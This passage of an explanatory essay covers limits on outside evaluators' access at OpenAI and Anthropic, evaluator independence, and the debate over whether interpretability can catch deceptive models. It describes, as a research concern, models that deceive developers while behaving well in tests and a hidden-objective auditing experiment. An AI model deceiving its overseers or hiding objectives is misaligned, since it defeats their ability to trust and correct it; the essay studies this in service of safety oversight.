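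Of the four projects at OpenAI, Goodfire's is the most relevant to internal review. According to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the project's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The post says this looks more like contract work than an independent check.

Critics have complained mostly about other limits. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators at OpenAI can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve the company if it wants to have substantive conversations with employees who haven't been approved. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce's *Announcing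 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

The limits soon caused a public dispute. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to one part of a model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, accused Meinke of misrepresenting the initial offer. Chen said that evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run and could ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell how restrictive the terms are. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, said Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

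Outside reviewers also can't always publish what they are allowed to examine. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe how the redactions affected them, but readers have to trust its judgement on evidence they can't see.

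That makes evaluators' independence especially important. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The EU rules require the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

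For now, access to weights may matter less to outside reviewers than access to staff and documents. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, auditors who could search the right part of the training data often found the objective almost immediately. Weights would become more useful to reviewers if the tools for reading them improved.

### Should anyone rely on internal review?

Researchers disagree about how much better those tools can get. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers should work much harder to understand their models. Scale AI's *Diagnosing AI* quotes him calling it "unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how AI models work, and warning that the field must move fast to mature "in time to matter". His case is strongest for deception, because a model that was deceiving its developers might also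 behave well in tests, so they would need to look inside it to catch it "red-handed".

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of trying to explain networks part by part had produced little of practical use. They argued that a large model is a complex system, and such systems rarely have an explanation that is complete yet short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred to start with patterns spread across many neurons, such as the directions used for steering. Their objection therefore applies more to decompiling a whole model than to looking inside one at all.

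In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted that either interpretability tools or behavioural tests could give high confidence that a very capable model was honest. Current tools miss some of what a model represents, so a search that finds no deception is weak evidence that there is none. He still wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several safeguards.

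A second safeguard helps more when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 50%. If the failures are independent, together they miss only 10%, so even a mediocre check halves the number of deceptive models that get through. But if the internal check misses every deceptive model that the tests miss, the combined figure remains 20%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because researchers have no collection of naturally deceptive models to test.

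Researchers have since moved towards more modest uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team described turning from complete reverse engineering to methods that help with specific safety problems. Scale AI, which builds evaluations, argues that researchers should use tests to decide where to look inside a model, then run further tests to confirm any repair. The case of Claude's Russian answers partly supports Amodei. Internal tools helped reviewers find the cause, but the remedy was to correct the training data.
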